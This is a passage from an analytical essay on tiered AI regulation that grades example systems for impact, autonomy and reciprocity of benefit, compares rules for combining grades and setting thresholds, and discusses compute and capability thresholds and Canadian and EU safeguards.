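Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends identifying everyone's roles and looking for troubling combinations before a fuller ethical analysis. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025) applies this method to services that process cryptocurrency transactions outside the main blockchain. The paper identifies two especially problematic combinations: people who decide and gain without bearing much of the risk, and people who bear the risk without gaining or deciding.

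The rollup study also shows why an assessor needs more than yes-or-no answers. In 111 of the 129 projects it examined, operators could change the software immediately, leaving users no time to withdraw their money first. Some services had an emergency route for transactions, but ordinary users would have found it impractical. A right to refuse should therefore count only if people can use it. Similarly, someone who saves a small fee while risking a large deposit benefits, but is in much the same position as someone who only bears the risk.

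The table applies the five questions to three familiar cases.

| Question | Vaccination | Factory pollution | Tenant screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk? | The person who gets the vaccine | People living nearby | Applicants |
| Who gains? | Mostly the same person, and others if the disease spreads less | Owners and customers, and neighbours with jobs there | Landlords, the company and some applicants |
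| Who decides? | The patient or a parent, within public rules | The owner, within public rules | The company and the landlord |
| Can they refuse? | Usually | Only by moving away | Usually only by giving up the flat |
| Does anyone compensate them? | In some countries | Sometimes | Rarely, unless they find out and complain |

Vaccination usually has high reciprocity, but it has less for someone at little risk from the disease who gets vaccinated mainly to protect others. Pollution usually has low reciprocity, although a neighbour who works at the factory gains more from it than one who doesn't. Tenant screening can help an applicant who pays rent reliably but has no credit history, because the landlord might otherwise have refused them, but it doesn't benefit an applicant whom the score wrongly rejects.

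Reciprocity is how far the people who bear a system's risks share in its benefits, so its grade should mainly reflect their gains and compensation. Who decides and who can refuse are also useful evidence. People who know the risk, have a real alternative and choose the system anyway probably expect to benefit. If people can't refuse, the provider should have to produce direct evidence that they gain.

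*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes what evidence of benefit could look like. A developer separately identifies who benefits and who is at risk, then gives reasons to believe that the benefits exist or can be expected. The risks that remain after safeguards go into a separate argument about justice. The paper quotes Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". Under this approach, a company couldn't raise its grade just by predicting that landlords would one day pass their savings on to tenants.

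A five-point scale could look like this:

| Grade | How far the people who bear the risk share in the benefits |
|---|---|
| 0 | They gain nothing, or almost nothing |
| 1 | A few gain, or most gain only a little compared with their risk |
| 2 | Many gain, but the benefit is doubtful or very uneven |
| 3 | Most gain clearly more than they risk, but an identifiable minority does not |
| 4 | The people who bear the risk are also the main beneficiaries, and they clearly gain more than they risk |

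This scale is illustrative. Nobody has tested whether assessors using it would agree, and they would probably disagree most about the boundary between 1 and 2.

### When benefits are diffuse

One objection is that benefits spread too widely to trace. For example, screening scores might reduce unpaid rent, which might lead landlords to lower rents or accept more tenants. Hansson's example of the two factories shows that indirect benefits can matter, but if an assessor counts every one, almost any product could seem to help everyone.

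Suppose screening scores save every tenant €60 a year, but 1% of applicants are wrongly refused, which costs each of them €1,500 in temporary accommodation. On average, an applicant gains €60 and loses €15, so the scores seem to leave applicants €45 better off.

Now suppose that all the wrong refusals fall on the tenth of applicants who have short credit histories. Their chance of a wrong refusal is 10%, so their expected loss is €150, and they are €90 worse off on average. The other applicants gain €60 each. The average across all applicants is still a gain of €45, but it is a poor guide to whether the people at risk share in the benefits.

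If every applicant faced the same risk of a wrong refusal, they would all have a good reason to accept the arrangement beforehand, much as drivers accept the risks of traffic, even though those wrongly refused would end up worse off. When the risk falls on one group, its members don't have that reason.

An assessor should compare risks and benefits for each group, not only on average. Dividing people into smaller and smaller groups will eventually turn up someone who only loses, so a sensible place to stop is with groups identifiable in advance, such as applicants with short credit histories.

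### Consent and compensation

Some would say consent matters more than benefit. Taking a risk for your own reasons is different from having someone else decide that the risk is good for you.

Requiring everyone's consent is impractical, however. Hansson points out that each resident of a town could then stop all the others from driving, and those drivers could stop the resident from heating a house with coal. Relying on hypothetical consent avoids these vetoes, but people follow different rules for deciding under uncertainty. A cautious applicant and a bold one might give different answers even if they agreed on every probability.

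Consent to AI systems is often weak. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, compare AI governance with standards of explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent, and find shortcomings in participation, accountability and freedom from coercion. An applicant who ticks a box to allow screening has given explicit consent, but that consent means little if every landlord in the area requires it.

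*Dominating Risk Impositions* offers the less demanding alternative of giving people some control over the risks they bear. They could take part in decisions, challenge a risk and hold those who impose it to account, without each having a veto. An applicant might be unable to stop a landlord from using a score but could still contest the result.

It is also better to record consent separately from benefit, because a single combined number wouldn't show whether a person had consented, benefited or both. A baby benefits from a vaccine without consenting to it, while a healthy volunteer in a drug trial may consent without any medical benefit. A high reciprocity grade shouldn't remove anyone's right to refuse, or a company could force a product on people by showing that it was good for them.

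Companies could also buy permission to cause harm. Fletcher treats compensation as a substitute for the security a victim has lost, and allows the risky activity to continue. That is reasonable for a flooded mine, but money is a poor substitute for a person's health or home. If every payment raised the reciprocity grade, a wealthy company could obtain lighter duties for a system that remained just as dangerous.

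Ignoring compensation would be a mistake too. A company that promptly pays for an applicant's temporary accommodation after a wrong refusal treats the applicant better than a company that pays nothing, and a rule should give companies a reason to pay. One compromise would let compensation raise the grade by at most one point, and only if it covers the loss and victims don't have to sue. Compensation shouldn't count for death or permanent injury.

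Compensation should not lower the impact grade, because paying a victim afterwards doesn't make the harm less likely. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand make a related point about nuclear risk. They argue that fairness should mean protecting people's basic capabilities, which is a reason to reduce risks and not merely move them from one party to another.

### Reciprocity grades for the test systems

The tenant-screening score gets a 1 for reciprocity. Landlords and the company receive most of the benefit, while applicants bear the risk of losing a home. The grade is 1 rather than 0 because the score may help some applicants who would otherwise have trouble proving they are reliable. Good evidence that it helps many such applicants could raise the grade to 2, as could automatic compensation for wrong refusals. The grade would fall to 0 if the score were used only to reject people whom landlords would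 otherwise have accepted.

The coding agent gets a 4 for reciprocity. The firm bears nearly all of the risk to its test repository and gains from any useful code. The engineers may lose a few hours to the agent's mistakes, but the agent also saves them work. If the firm used the experiment to decide which engineers to dismiss, they would bear a serious risk for the firm's benefit, and the agent would need new grades for both impact and reciprocity.

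The companion chatbot gets a 2, but any grade from 1 to 3 is defensible. Its users bear most of the risk, but unlike rejected tenants, they also get the companionship they wanted. An assessor who gives most weight to ordinary users, who enjoy the chatbot and can stop whenever they like, might choose a 3.

An assessor who focuses on the users most likely to become dependent might give the chatbot a 1. Their continued use is weak evidence that they benefit, because difficulty in stopping is part of the harm. The company may also earn more the longer they keep using it. Chakraborty warns that a system that exploits loneliness can be socially damaging even if it performs well.

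The 2 reflects uncertainty about how many users fall into each group and how much they gain or lose. A study that followed heavy users for a year or more, alongside similar people who don't use a chatbot, could reduce that uncertainty. If the heavy users became less lonely and kept their other relationships, a 3 would be easier to defend. If they became more isolated while the company's income from them rose, the grade should be a 1.

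## Combining the properties and setting the thresholds

Each test system has three grades, but a tiered rule has to place it in a single tier. A combined score replaces the reciprocity grade with one-sidedness, which is 4 minus that grade, so that a higher grade always counts toward stricter oversight.

The simplest ways to combine the grades are to add them, take the highest, or multiply them.

| System | Impact | Autonomy | One-sidedness | Sum | Maximum | Product |
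|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant-screening score | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Coding agent | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Companion chatbot | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 12 |

Adding the grades ranks the tenant-screening score and the chatbot joint first. Taking the maximum ranks the coding agent first, while multiplying the grades ranks it last. The grades are the same in each case, so the rankings differ only because of the rule used to combine them.

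### What each rule assumes

Adding the grades lets one property make up for another at a fixed rate. A point of autonomy counts as much as a point of impact, so a system that can cause people to lose their homes could get the same score as one that wastes their time, provided a person approves more of its actions. Weights change the rate, but one property can still make up for another. Counting impact twice gives scores of 10, 6 and 10, and someone then has to justify counting it twice rather than three times. Canada's questionnaire also adds points, and the maximum score for each area acts as a weight.

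If the score is the maximum grade, low grades can't offset a high one. Toh and Jain's proposal takes this approach, assigning the highest tier that any of its criteria indicates. The method makes sense if each property is dangerous by itself, but autonomy usually isn't. The coding agent ranks first because it works alone for hours, although it can damage only a test repository. Grades below the maximum also have no effect on the score. If landlords let the tenant-screening score reject applicants automatically, its autonomy would rise but its maximum would still be 3.

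Multiplying assumes that the properties matter mainly in combination. A system that acts alone is more worrying if it can do serious harm, and more worrying still if the people it harms get nothing from it. Multiplying therefore ranks the chatbot above the tenant-screening score, even though their grades have the same sum. The chatbot's grades for autonomy and one-sidedness are both 2, which multiply to 4, while the tenant-screening score's grades of 1 and 3 multiply to 3.

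Multiplying the grades is a problem because a single zero makes the whole score zero. An unsupervised treatment system that could kill many patients but offers those same patients a large benefit would have grades of 4, 4 and 0. It would score 0, and few regulators would want it in the lowest tier. Adding 1 to each grade before multiplying helps. The treatment system then scores 25, above the coding agent at 10 but still below the tenant-screening software at 32 and the chatbot at 36.

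Sums and products also assume that the steps between grades are equal. In *General capability* (2026), Lewis argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which every unit represents the same amount. The grades for impact, autonomy and one-sidedness have the same weakness. A 4 for impact is worse than a 3, but nobody has shown that the gap equals the one between 1 and 2.

Suppose an assessor thinks the steps between higher grades are larger and relabels the grades 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. The systems' properties and the order of the grades stay the same.

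| System | New sum | New maximum | New product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant-screening score | 9 | 4 | 16 |
| Coding agent | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Companion chatbot | 8 | 4 | 16 |

The chatbot falls from joint first to last in the ranking by sum and loses its lead in the ranking by product. Only the ranking by maximum stays the same, though it still depends on a 4 for autonomy being comparable to a 4 for impact.

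A regulator could avoid the arithmetic by listing the combinations that belong in each tier. For example, the top tier could cover any system graded at least 3 for impact and at least 3 for either autonomy or one-sidedness. The tenant-screening score would qualify, but the coding agent would not. The chatbot would qualify only if its autonomy or one-sidedness rose to 3. Such a rule still contains value judgements, but a regulator can defend them in words, without claiming that a point of autonomy is worth a point of harm. It is probably the best of these options for three or four tiers, but with many more, the list of combinations would become hard to follow.

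### When one disputed grade decides the tier

If the regulator uses the sum and starts the top tier at 7, that tier includes the tenant-screening score and the chatbot but not the coding agent.

The chatbot's tier depends on its reciprocity grade, which is disputed. That grade could reasonably be anything from 1 to 3, so the chatbot's one-sidedness could also be anything from 1 to 3, and its sum anything from 6 to 8. Two assessors could therefore put the chatbot in different tiers even if they agreed completely about how it works.

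Changing how the grades are combined doesn't settle the dispute over reciprocity. Multiplying the grades gives the chatbot a score from 6 to 18, depending on its reciprocity grade, so the disagreement matters even more. Taking the highest grade gives it a 3 regardless, but only because reciprocity no longer affects the score.

The position of the threshold affects how often this happens. Of the 125 possible combinations of grades, 37 add up to 6 or 7, and a one-point disagreement could move any of these across a threshold at 7. Only 16 combinations add up to 9 or 10, so a threshold at 10 would leave fewer systems in doubt. But real systems won't be spread evenly over the combinations, so a regulator should grade a sample first and see where they cluster. A threshold in a gap between clusters causes fewer disputes, but it may be the wrong place to start the stricter duties.

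### Deriving a threshold from the costs of error

A more principled way to choose a threshold is to compare the two mistakes a regulator can make. Putting a safe system in the strict tier costs *C*, and putting a dangerous one in the lenient tier costs *L*. If *p* is the probability that the system is dangerous, the expected cost of error is:

- (1 − *p*) × *C* in the strict tier
- *p* × *L* in the lenient tier

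The strict tier is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, or:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If missing a danger is nine times as bad as needless strictness, then *C* = 1, *L* = 9 and the cut-off is 0.1. At that probability, both tiers have an expected loss of 0.9. A system with a 30% chance of being dangerous belongs in the strict tier even though it is probably safe, because the expected loss is 0.7 in the strict tier and 2.7 in the lenient one.

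The formula gives a probability, which the regulator still has to connect to a score. A record of how many past systems with each score turned out to be dangerous could provide that connection.

| Sum | Share that was dangerous | Tier if *L* = 4 (cut-off 0.2) | Tier if *L* = 9 (cut-off 0.1) | Tier if *L* = 19 (cut-off 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | Lenient | Lenient | Lenient |
| 6 | 8% | Lenient | Lenient | Strict |
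| 7 | 14% | Lenient | Strict | Strict |
| 8 | 25% | Strict | Strict | Strict |

A threshold of 7 is right for *L* = 9, but doubling or halving *L* moves the threshold by one point. The record used here is invented, and a regulator who starts the top tier at 7 without a real one is making an educated guess.

The derivation also assumes that the strict tier's safeguards remove the danger. If they prevent only half of the loss, the cut-off becomes *C* / (*C* + 0.5*L*), or about 0.18, and the threshold in the table rises to 8. The threshold rises because weak safeguards do less to justify burdening a system that is probably safe. It is better to find safeguards that work than to apply weak ones to more systems.

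People disagree about *C* and *L* partly because the two losses fall on different people. If the regulator is too strict with the chatbot, the company loses money and some lonely users wait longer for a product that would have helped them. If the regulator is too lenient, other users become dependent or get bad advice in a crisis. Nobody bears both losses, so people can't tell the right ratio from their own experience.

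Lenders have an easier version of this problem. *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) describes how they score borrowers continuously but move the cut-off for approving loans as the economy and their appetite for risk change. A lender can compare the customers it loses by being too strict with the money it loses on unpaid loans by being too lenient, because both losses affect its own accounts, whereas a regulator has to weigh losses that fall on other people.

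The estimates are also uncertain for a new technology. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The risk of entrenching bad rules belongs in *C*, and the risk of harm from waiting belongs in *L*. Someone who thinks bad rules are hard to repeal will set *C* higher, and someone who expects irreversible disasters will set *L* higher. They have to state that disagreement openly to use the formula, which can't resolve it for them.

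### Training compute as a proxy

For general-purpose models, lawmakers have mostly avoided grading danger directly and used training compute instead. This is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. A common approximation multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by 6. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need:

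6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so is subject to extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, starts at 10²⁶, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The example model would therefore exceed the EU threshold but not California's. Schwab and colleagues note that Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada also fall below 10²⁶ on outside estimates. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws too.

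Compute is a practical threshold because a company can estimate it before training begins, and nobody has to judge how dangerous the model is. But compute is an input to training, and the same amount can produce very different models.

Thresholds were disputed in 2023, when EU negotiators considered adding tiers for "very capable" foundation models and for general-purpose systems "at scale". Google's paper *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* opposed thresholds based on compute, training data or numbers of users. Two developers can use the same amount of compute even though only one has checked its data and tested for safety. Better algorithms can achieve the same performance with less compute, and a small model can copy the behaviour of a larger one. User numbers are also a poor measure, because a system with few users can have large effects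 if they make decisions in critical sectors. Google compared performance tests to crash tests for cars, which measure how a car protects people rather than how it was built.

Google had an interest in the outcome, since it was likely to have models in any top tier. It also wanted voluntary codes to define the tests, which would have given companies a large say in their own classification. It conceded that performance tests were immature and that capability isn't the same as risk. The final Act still used a compute threshold. That was reasonable in 2023, when the alternative tests didn't yet exist, but Google's warning about efficiency has held up.

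On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the reinforcement learning after the main training run, and that many models used considerably less. Someone pointed out in reply that Anthropic's largest models could still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations, because the disclosure covers only "most" models.

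Even so, some of the world's most capable models can fall below the threshold California chose to identify frontier models. The problem will grow if efficiency keeps improving. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, barely above the lower European threshold.

Lowering the threshold covers more capable models, but also more small developers. In October 2026, the investor David Sacks criticised a draft federal bill that he attributed to Anthropic and that would start at 10²⁵. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports his warning that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks is arguing that the lower threshold would produce many mistakes of the kind to which the error formula assigns *C*.

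California reduced that burden with a second threshold. An early California Assembly committee analysis explains that an amendment to SB 53 added annual revenue of $100 million to the definition of a large developer, to spare startups. A later Assembly analysis records that legislators raised the figure to $500 million. Developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold still have some duties, and those above both have more. A revenue threshold is sensible if the aim is to match duties to what a company can afford, but revenue is a poor measure of danger because a small company's model can do as much harm as a large company's.

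### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that some developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy biological or chemical weapons. An assessor could test for this by comparing the success rates of novices who attempt a simulated sequence of steps with the model's help and novices who attempt it without.

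This comes much closer to measuring the danger. It also avoids part of Lewis's objection, because a pass mark doesn't require a scale with equal units. The assessor only has to decide whether the model's help reaches an unacceptable level.

But a company can't test a model's capabilities before the model exists, so it can't know its duties when it plans a training run. The result also depends on the tester. A model may fail because the test was badly designed, or because nobody found the right way to prompt it. And the most important capabilities can be the hardest for outsiders to check.

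Many researchers worry about AI automating AI research, since models could then improve faster than people can oversee them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an Anthropic risk report from February, had also found that the company relied substantially on non-public evidence.

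Anthropic has used capability judgements to place models in numbered safety levels. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the company's decision to release that model at level ASL-3, but thought the process for deciding levels was breaking down and might give the wrong answer for later models. Unlike a company's own capability threshold, a legal one has to be something a regulator can verify and enforce when the company disagrees.

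Pretraining loss is a possible compromise. It measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, so it reflects better algorithms and data as well as more compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In response, Kaplan described loss as an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. One problem is that reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so two models with the same pretraining loss can end up with very different abilities.

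A regulator can use more than one measure. It can use training compute to decide which developers must run tests, and the test results to decide which safeguards they need. Errors in judging danger by compute then matter less, as long as the threshold is low enough to catch most dangerous models. It is now doubtful that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations is low enough.

None of these proxies would help classify the tenant-screening score. A company could use a laptop to train the model that produces it, and tests would find no dangerous capabilities. Compute, loss and capability thresholds classify powerful general-purpose models, so a rule for particular uses still needs to grade the effects on people.

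### Schemes that use several properties

Several researchers have proposed schemes that classify AI systems by more than one property. None includes reciprocity of benefit, but they show the results of applying a combination rule to real systems.

Ning and Ding (2026), in *An Onto-Relational-Sophic Framework for Governing Synthetic Minds*, place AI systems on a spectrum using three properties. These are autonomy, social embedding (how deeply a system takes part in human social life) and moral relevance (how far the system is a moral agent or itself deserves moral concern). The result is three categories:

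- Instrumental Agents, such as industrial robots and narrow classifiers, are low on all three.
- Relational Companions, such as AI caregivers and therapeutic chatbots, have moderate to high autonomy and significant social embedding.
- Synthetic Citizens, which are mostly hypothetical, are high on all three.

Ning and Ding admit that methods for measuring these properties don't yet exist and that the boundaries will always require judgement. Moral relevance is particularly hard to use in a rule, because two assessors who disagree about whether a chatbot can have interests of its own are unlikely to settle the question by testing the chatbot.

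*Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, uses four dimensions: cyber (computing and memory), physical (a body that acts in the world), social (relationships with people) and thinking (planning and setting goals). An assessor grades each dimension as minimal, moderate or deep, then compares the pattern of grades with three tiers.

| Tier | Pattern | Examples |
|---|---|---|
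| Confined Actors | One or two dimensions at least moderate, social minimal | Robot arms, recommendation algorithms |
| Socially-Aware Interactors | Three or more dimensions, with social at least moderate | Companion robots, AI tutors |
| CPST-Integrated Agents | All four dimensions deep, with long-term goals | Future general AI systems |

This is a pattern rule that gives priority to the social dimension. A system with at least moderate social integration is a candidate for the middle tier whatever its other grades, because relationships create expectations and dependence that ordinary product law doesn't address.

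The patterns don't fit every system. A warehouse robot that is deep on the cyber, physical and thinking dimensions but has no social role has too many dimensions to be a Confined Actor and too little social integration to be a Socially-Aware Interactor. Eight of the 81 possible profiles fall into this gap. The priority rule also makes a simple chatbot with moderate grades only for cyber and social a candidate for a tier whose definition requires a third dimension. Ning and Ding propose a review process for borderline cases and acknowledge that the boundaries need to be more precise.

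The test systems expose a larger problem.

| System | Spectrum | *Beyond Tools and Persons* |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant-screening score | Instrumental Agent | Confined Actor |
| Coding agent | Unclear (high autonomy, little social embedding) | Confined Actor |
| Companion chatbot | Relational Companion | Socially-Aware Interactor |

Both schemes put the tenant-screening score in the lowest category, although it can cost someone a home. An applicant has no relationship with the score and may not know about it, so it has almost no social integration. Ning and Ding intend their schemes to add to the EU's risk tiers, not replace them, and the Act could still treat the score as high-risk. But unless it grades impact separately, a scheme based on a system's characteristics can miss the system's effects on people who never use it.

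Engin and Hand question whether fixed categories are enough. They would track three dimensions over time: who makes the decision, how independently the system runs, and who is accountable. They would keep categories as adjustable thresholds on those dimensions. In one of their examples, lenders introduced tools to support credit decisions. Human reviewers increasingly deferred to the tools, until the tools were effectively making the decisions, but their official category didn't change.

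The same could happen with tenant screening. Suppose landlords at first choose someone other than the highest-scoring applicant in 30% of cases, but three years later do so in only 2%. The software hasn't changed and landlords still have the final say, but the score now effectively determines who gets the tenancy. Engin and Hand suggest that hospitals track how often clinicians override diagnostic systems, and a regulator could ask large landlords for similar figures.

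This is the most convincing part of their argument, because a single assessment before sale can't detect such a change. But they don't say what override rate should count as a threshold, and they acknowledge that a system's position on each dimension is hard to measure. A low override rate can also mean the advice is good.

### Adaptability and legal certainty

Engin and Hand also recognise that too much flexibility causes uncertainty. They compare the trade-off to one in statistics, where a model that is too simple misses real patterns and one that is too sensitive fits noise. Fixed tiers will miss new dangers, but companies will be unable to plan if the tiers change with every new study.

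California's proposals have differed on this. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required an agency to update the definition of a covered model every year, and would have kept the original definition in force if the agency failed to act in time. SB 53 took the more certain route. According to the later Assembly analysis, its drafters removed a power for the Attorney General to make adjustments by regulation. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would allow adjustment, with a criterion of 10²⁶ operations "or the adjusted threshold" that a commission sets.

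Anthropic's disclosure strengthens the case for adjustable thresholds. A legislature that writes a compute threshold into a statute has to amend it each time training becomes more efficient. But an agency free to change the threshold at will could lower it after a company had spent heavily on a model, or raise it under political pressure.

A reasonable compromise is to fix the properties and the procedure in law and let an agency change the thresholds. The agency could review each threshold once a year, publish its evidence and give companies six months' notice of any change, with a faster process for emergencies. Companies would then know what the rule measures and when a threshold might change, though not its future value.

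Another option is to rely less on the threshold. In November 2026, officials recommended that California set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If every company has some duties, a model just below the threshold still gets some oversight, and a badly placed threshold does less damage. A baseline would also reduce disputes over scope, which have often obstructed legislation, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. But the baseline has to be cheap to comply with, or it recreates the burden on small companies that the threshold was meant to avoid.

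### When to reclassify a system

Even if the thresholds stay the same, a system's grades can change. *Beyond Tools and Persons* proposes reassessing a system after a major software update, after a set period such as 12 months, or when users or others report a significant change in how people relate to it. A general rule could use four triggers:

- The system changes, for example through a new model or tool.
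- Its use changes, even if the software does not.
- New evidence appears about its effects.
- A fixed period has passed since the last assessment.

If the firm gives the coding agent access to its live product, where mistakes could seriously harm customers, the agent's impact grade might rise from 1 to 3. Its sum would then rise from 5 to 7, which would put it in the top tier. If landlords use the tenant-screening score to reject applicants automatically, its autonomy grade rises to at least 2 and its sum to at least 8. The company that sells the score may not know that landlords are doing this, so the rules also need to require deployers to report changes in use.

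Connecting systems can also be a trigger. Ning and Ding point out that several agents might each count as simple instruments, while the group acts much more independently than any one of them. Grading each agent separately would miss the group's greater independence.

Systems should also be able to move to a lower tier. If new evidence raised the chatbot's reciprocity grade to 3, its sum would fall to 6. A company that can never leave the top tier has less reason to pay for studies of its users or to make its product safer.

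A system near a threshold could move between tiers with each new piece of evidence. One solution is to set the threshold for moving down below the threshold for moving up. The chatbot might enter the top tier at 7 but leave it only at 5. This makes tier assignments more stable but creates some unfairness, because two identical systems with a sum of 6 could have different duties depending on their history. Requiring the evidence for a lower tier to hold for a year before a system moves down would provide similar stability, and the unfairness would be temporary.

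When a system moves to a higher tier, *Beyond Tools and Persons* recommends a grace period for meeting the new duties. That is sensible for paperwork but could be dangerous if the system has just begun to cause serious harm, so the most urgent safeguards should apply at once.

### Designing to stay under a threshold

A threshold gives companies a reason to stop just short of it. A developer might plan a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, or train a small model to copy a larger one. Ning and Ding call such behaviour "tier gaming" and give the example of a manufacturer that removes a product's obvious social cues while keeping its emotional effect through subtler means.

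The combination rule determines how a company can best game the tiers. With a sum, a company can reduce its total by changing whichever grade is easiest to change. The tenant-screening company could start compensating wrongly refused applicants, which might raise its reciprocity grade from 1 to 2 and reduce its sum from 7 to 6. Applicants would be better off, but the screening score would leave the top tier while still causing just as many wrongful refusals. With a product, the most effective strategy is to get one grade down to zero. With a maximum, the company has to lower every grade that is at the top, which is harder.

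A company games a threshold when it lowers its system's grade without reducing the danger, for example by adding an approver who clicks "yes" to everything. If the approver takes the job seriously, the system really is less autonomous, and the rule has worked as intended. Regulators therefore need evidence of how a system operates, as well as its design documents.

Larger steps between tiers also give companies more reason to avoid the higher one. If entering the top tier costs a company €2 million, it has a financial incentive to spend up to that much avoiding it. Dividing the same duties among several smaller steps reduces the gain from staying below any one threshold, but creates more thresholds to dispute. A minimum tier for systems with an impact grade of 3 or more would close the most worrying route to lighter oversight, because no improvement in autonomy or reciprocity could then move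 a system that might cause people to lose their homes or health into the lightest tier.

A law that uses compute thresholds also has to count later modifications. SB 1047 would have covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model if the extra training exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million. These two conditions would have protected small developers who adapt someone else's model, but they would also have created two more thresholds to stay under. A regulator could audit a random sample of systems just below a threshold. An unusual number of models at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and very few just above 10²⁶, would be a good reason to look more closely.

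## Which safeguards each tier requires and how well they work

Different safeguards address different problems, so a tier works only if its duties match the reason a system is in it.

| Problem | Safeguard | What it can leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| People don't know that a system affects them, or how | Disclosure | They may have no alternative |
| Nobody has checked what the provider claims | Audit | Mistakes in individual cases |
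| The system acts with too little control | Human approval, or limits on its actions | Bias that shows only across many cases |
| One group bears the risk and another benefits | Appeal and compensation | The harm happens first, and victims who don't know the cause can't appeal |

Suppose the tenant-screening score wrongly marks down 10% of applicants with short credit histories, and a typical landlord sees two such applicants a year. The landlord will see a wrong score about once every five years and probably won't recognise it. Requiring a second person to approve each refusal would add little, because that person would see the same few applications. An auditor with records of 10,000 applicants could find the pattern. Rejected applicants would still need a way to appeal, because even a perfect audit wouldn't get them the flat.

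### Duties in Canada and the EU

The table compares the duties at Canada's four impact levels with those for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. The Canadian columns follow the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive.

| Safeguard | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV | EU high-risk system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | As Level III | Deployers tell people when a listed system makes, or helps make, a decision about them |
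| Explanation | General explanation online | Reasons with every refusal | As Level II | As Level II | Reasons on request, for many decisions with serious effects |
| Review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts | Conformity assessment, which providers do themselves for most listed uses |
| Effects on different groups | None | Analysis required | As Level II | As Level II | Fundamental rights assessment by public bodies and some companies |
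| Human role | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | As Level III | People who can override or stop the system oversee it |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses and a completion check | Overseers need competence, training and authority |
| Permission to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers | Usually no government permission |

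The EU Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, and design the system to record logs. These duties will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

The biggest change on the Canadian scale comes at Level III, where the system may no longer make the final decision. Level IV mostly adds more of the same kinds of checks. Some duties stay the same at every level. The Government of Canada lists testing, monitoring, legal advice and ways to challenge a decision as baseline requirements. The directive therefore gives someone who loses a disability benefit because of a Level IV system no stronger right of appeal than someone inconvenienced by a Level I system, although other laws may provide one.

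The Canadian government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the changes increased transparency, made senior officials more accountable, and improved testing and monitoring. Its November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, proposed notice and basic training at every level, and approval by an assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II. It would also have required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and each time a person overrode the system. Those records would help show whether human involvement changes decisions.

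Expert review in Canada is closer to a check of documents than to an independent experiment. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* asks reviewers to examine the impact assessment, the data, the evidence of bias testing and the plans for managing risk, "without necessarily replicating the outputs". The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. It can reject their recommendations if it gives reasons, and should publish the review or a summary before the system goes into use. Reviewers also have to confirm the impact level, which helps catch understated risks, but a department that understates them enough to be rated Level I won't need a reviewer.

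### Matching the human role to the risk

Canada uses a single threshold to determine when a human must make the decision. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) instead proposes three forms of oversight. The first step is to grade how much a system influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Seriousness depends on how severe and how probable the harm is, and on whether someone could detect the error in time.

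| System's influence | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
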